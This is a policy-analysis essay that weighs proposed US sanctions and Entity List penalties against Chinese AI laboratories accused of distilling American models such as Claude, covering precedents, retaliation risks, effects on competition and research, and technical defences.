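In the closest precedent, the Obama administration prepared sanctions in the summer of 2015 against Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking, but never carried out the threat. That September, President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

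Supporters can fairly cite this as a case where pressure worked, but the threat of sanctions can't account for all of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Justice Department had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi later reorganized the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

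Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker, shows how much damage an Entity List entry can do. American prosecutors accused it of using secrets stolen from the memory-chip maker Micron. Commerce listed it in October 2018, citing the threat to companies that supply chips to the American military. Its American equipment suppliers withdrew and its plan to mass-produce memory chips stalled. But a chip factory needs specialized machines and people to service them, while an AI lab can keep training models on chips it already has. After Commerce listed Zhipu in 2025, the company went on building competitive models and, according to Anthropic, copying Claude.

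The Jinhua case also shows the risk of penalizing companies before anyone has tested the evidence. A federal judge acquitted the company of the theft in 2024, more than five years after the listing ruined its plans.

Listed companies can also reorganize. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon, which found that Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings. Sanctions under the 2022 trade-secrets law began only in February 2026, too recently to measure their effect.

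These cases suggest that penalties can hurt companies badly, though none isolates the effect of a penalty on theft. They also suggest that a threat may work best when the other government can order the conduct to stop. Beijing has shown with Manus that it can control its AI companies when it wants to.

### Penalties that leave a reason to stop

Just Security recommends increasing the pressure in stages because a company that has already lost everything has no reason to change. After adding a laboratory to the Entity List but before imposing full blocking sanctions, the government would stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to the laboratory for training, and freeze the property of the engineers and resellers involved. At each stage, it would state what the laboratory had to do to reduce the pressure, such as dismantling its networks of false accounts.

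H.R. 8283 would allow this approach but not require it, and it sets no conditions for ending a penalty. Any one department can block a company's removal from the Entity List, so a laboratory that stopped copying could reasonably expect to stay listed. Congress could improve the deterrent by requiring the agencies to review a company that had gone, say, two years without a new attack. A dishonest company might hide its copying during that time, so the review would have to include the American developers' logs.

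### Would a President use these powers?

The trade talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are a strong reason to doubt that the penalties would deter copying. Michigan Public reported that in April, when the House committee approved the bill, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset Xi before a planned visit to Beijing in May. At that summit, the leaders discussed trade, rare-earth metals and Taiwan, but the AI race drew little attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

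The threats of sanctions came in July, between summits. On 24 September Xi visited the White House, where the two governments launched a dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The governments extended a trade truce that was due to expire in November by only two months. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) notes that this left rare earths and technology restrictions for the next round of talks.

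The truce is so short that almost any date for new sanctions would fall just before a negotiation, so a President who wanted to avoid a quarrel would always have a reason to wait. Waiting weakens the deterrent, as the July threat showed. Moonshot still published its model five days after Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying Fable to build it.

But the talks haven't prevented every penalty. In October, less than a month after Xi's visit, the administration sanctioned five Chinese entities over secrets stolen from Google. In November it restricted overseas data centres as Trump headed to Asia. The October sanctions followed a criminal conviction, however, and no distillation case has led to one.

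The bill would probably change a President's behaviour only a little. Officials would have to investigate and publish names even during a negotiation, and Congress could then ask why nobody on the list had faced sanctions. The President could still decline to impose sanctions, or offer in the talks to withhold them if Beijing made the laboratories stop copying. Obama made a similar bargain in 2015. Such a bargain works only if Beijing believes that the sanctions would otherwise follow.

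### How could China retaliate?

The Chinese government rejects the accusation. In April its embassy said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property and opposes the "unjustified suppression" of its companies. After the July threats, the Ministry of Commerce called the American approach "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

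The ministry also argued that Chinese models came out at around the same time as the leading American ones, and that some lead the world in certain fields. The timing is weak evidence against copying, because a company can train its model on the outputs of one version of Claude and still release it in the same month as the next version. The lead in some fields is stronger evidence, since distillation can't easily explain abilities that the copied model lacks.

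China can do little to retaliate directly against Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither does much business there. Just Security describes restrictions on critical minerals as the more serious threat, because the United States can't yet separate heavy rare earths on a meaningful scale. China has used such restrictions before, and in September American officials were already complaining that deliveries were falling short. A penalty meant to protect AI developers could therefore hurt carmakers and defence contractors.

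Just Security recommends basing each step on documented conduct, offering clear conditions for reversal and preparing for shortages in advance. That should reduce the risk, but Beijing decides what counts as a provocation, and it has already called the accusations unfounded. Preparing for shortages is more reliable than the other two measures, but H.R. 8283 does not provide for it. The risk would also be much smaller if Washington sanctioned a little-known reseller instead of Alibaba.

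### What would American companies and researchers lose?

Many American companies build on Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, for example, acknowledged that a version of its programming tool Cursor was based on a Moonshot model. According to Fedasiuk, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia develops its own open models, but it also sells more chips when more companies run models themselves. The investor Bill Gurley has argued that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles.

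Supporters reply that the bill penalizes the copier, not the people who use its models, and that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. This is a good answer for the Attackers List and the Entity List, but a weaker one for blocking sanctions, which might force American companies to stop running a blocked company's model unless the Treasury licensed its use.

Fedasiuk would require AI services to disclose which model they are built on, so customers could judge the risk themselves. Congress is considering stricter proposals. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would have the Pentagon ban models from ten Chinese developers and models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. An American company that trained its model on Zhipu's outputs might be unable to sell it to the Pentagon, even if H.R. 8283 never became law.

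Penalties could also make research less open. American researchers have published training data that they produced with Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese laboratory that feared sanctions might publish less about its methods, since the details could become evidence, and an American university might avoid working with it. Just Security accepts part of this concern and would exempt talks about AI safety from an Entity List ban. Supporters could reply that copying also makes research less open, because it has led Anthropic to hide more of Claude's reasoning from everyone. If penalties worked, developers would have less need for such measures.

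### Would the bill protect large AI companies from competition?

American AI laboratories have mostly asked for kinds of help that the bill would not provide. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's February statement that distillation on this scale requires "a coordinated response across the AI industry, cloud providers, and policymakers". That month, OpenAI asked the government to work with industry on norms and best practices. Both statements came before the bill, and neither called for sanctions. In July, Anthropic cited unauthorized distillation when it urged tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

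Anthropic and OpenAI would gain commercially if penalties weakened their cheapest rivals. Fedasiuk writes that protecting the two companies from theft is a national security interest, but "protecting them from competition is not". He would therefore punish fraud and leave companies free to learn from the open internet or from open models. The bill goes further by also covering customers who commit no fraud but breach a ban on training competing models.

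Whether the cost to competition is justified depends on how much the security benefit is worth, and some critics think the government hasn't established that. In an essay first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. Even Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much the campaigns are speeding up Chinese AI. Supporters reply that the government can't wait for an exact figure while the copying continues. The bill's first assessment might provide a better estimate, which is a reason to carry it out before imposing the harshest penalties.

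### Are American developers guilty of the same thing?

American companies trained their own models on text and pictures that other people made, mostly without asking. Elon Musk, whose company develops the rival model Grok, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after its February disclosure. China's Ministry of Commerce also alleges double standards and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

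The ministry is right that Americans distil Chinese models, but this is a poor comparison. Developers such as Zhipu publish their weights for others to use, and anyone who follows the licence has permission, which Anthropic does not give its rivals.

The comparison with authors and artists is harder to dismiss. Fedasiuk answers that American law can hold American companies to account. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that American developers behaved better. Many other authors are still suing, and the developers maintain that they don't need permission to train on published work.

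Just Security adds that the copiers used tens of thousands of false accounts and are from a country whose military uses commercial AI. Its main answer is that the government's interest in security doesn't depend on Anthropic's own past conduct. A state can reasonably stop a rival's army from acquiring a dangerous capability even if the capability's owner once infringed copyright.

That answer justifies penalties for copying that threatens security, but not for a harmless foreign start-up that breaks a contract. Just Security acknowledges that American developers may have violated websites' terms when they collected training data. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore strongest against the part of the bill that treats a breach of terms as an attack, and much weaker against the parts about fraud and evasion. Narrowing the definition would also help American diplomats, who have to persuade allies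 whose own publishers and artists are among those complaining.

### Better defences or cheaper American models

Technical defences reduce what a copier gains, which lowers the loss needed to deter copying. If Anthropic's safeguards cut the value of copying from $20 million to $5 million, then with p at 30 per cent and q at 5 per cent, the loss needed to deter a laboratory falls from $80 million to $20 million. Defences also take effect without a presidential decision and give Beijing less reason to retaliate. Zhou reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has suggested that technical defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

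In August, Fedasiuk called American developers' interfaces "embarrassingly porous" and described sanctions as a backstop to the companies' own defences. Anthropic has since announced large reductions in the reasoning that copiers can extract, and better safeguards have reportedly helped to delay GLM-5.5. The evidence that these defences have affected Chinese developers is stronger than any evidence that the government's threats have.

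Copiers can get around one developer's defences by turning to another developer's models. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had warned of this in October and urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. A penalty avoids this weakness because it applies to the company whichever American model it copies.

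Copiers are also adapting in other ways. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output. Papers and patents often appear months after the work they describe, so the review can't show whether the July threats had any effect.

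Businesses choose Chinese models largely because they are free to download and cheap to run. Cheaper American open-weight models would give those businesses a substitute, which penalties for copying wouldn't do. Fedasiuk wants the federal government to pay for computing time and promise to buy services built on American open models. He cites an estimate that a national AI research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, not including support for open models.

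In October the American start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released Beam, an open-weight programming model. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion at a time to save computing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* supports competing through open models, on the expectation that China will reach advanced AI within a few years whatever Washington does. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, puts more weight on enforcement. He would punish illicit distillation and cut Chinese laboratories off from American cloud services.

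American open models would not deter copying and could make it easier. A Chinese laboratory could train on Beam's outputs without using false accounts, and the bill wouldn't treat that as an attack because Beam isn't a closed model. If American open models became nearly as capable as Claude, laboratories would have less reason to commit fraud, but only because Americans would already have published most of what the laboratories wanted.
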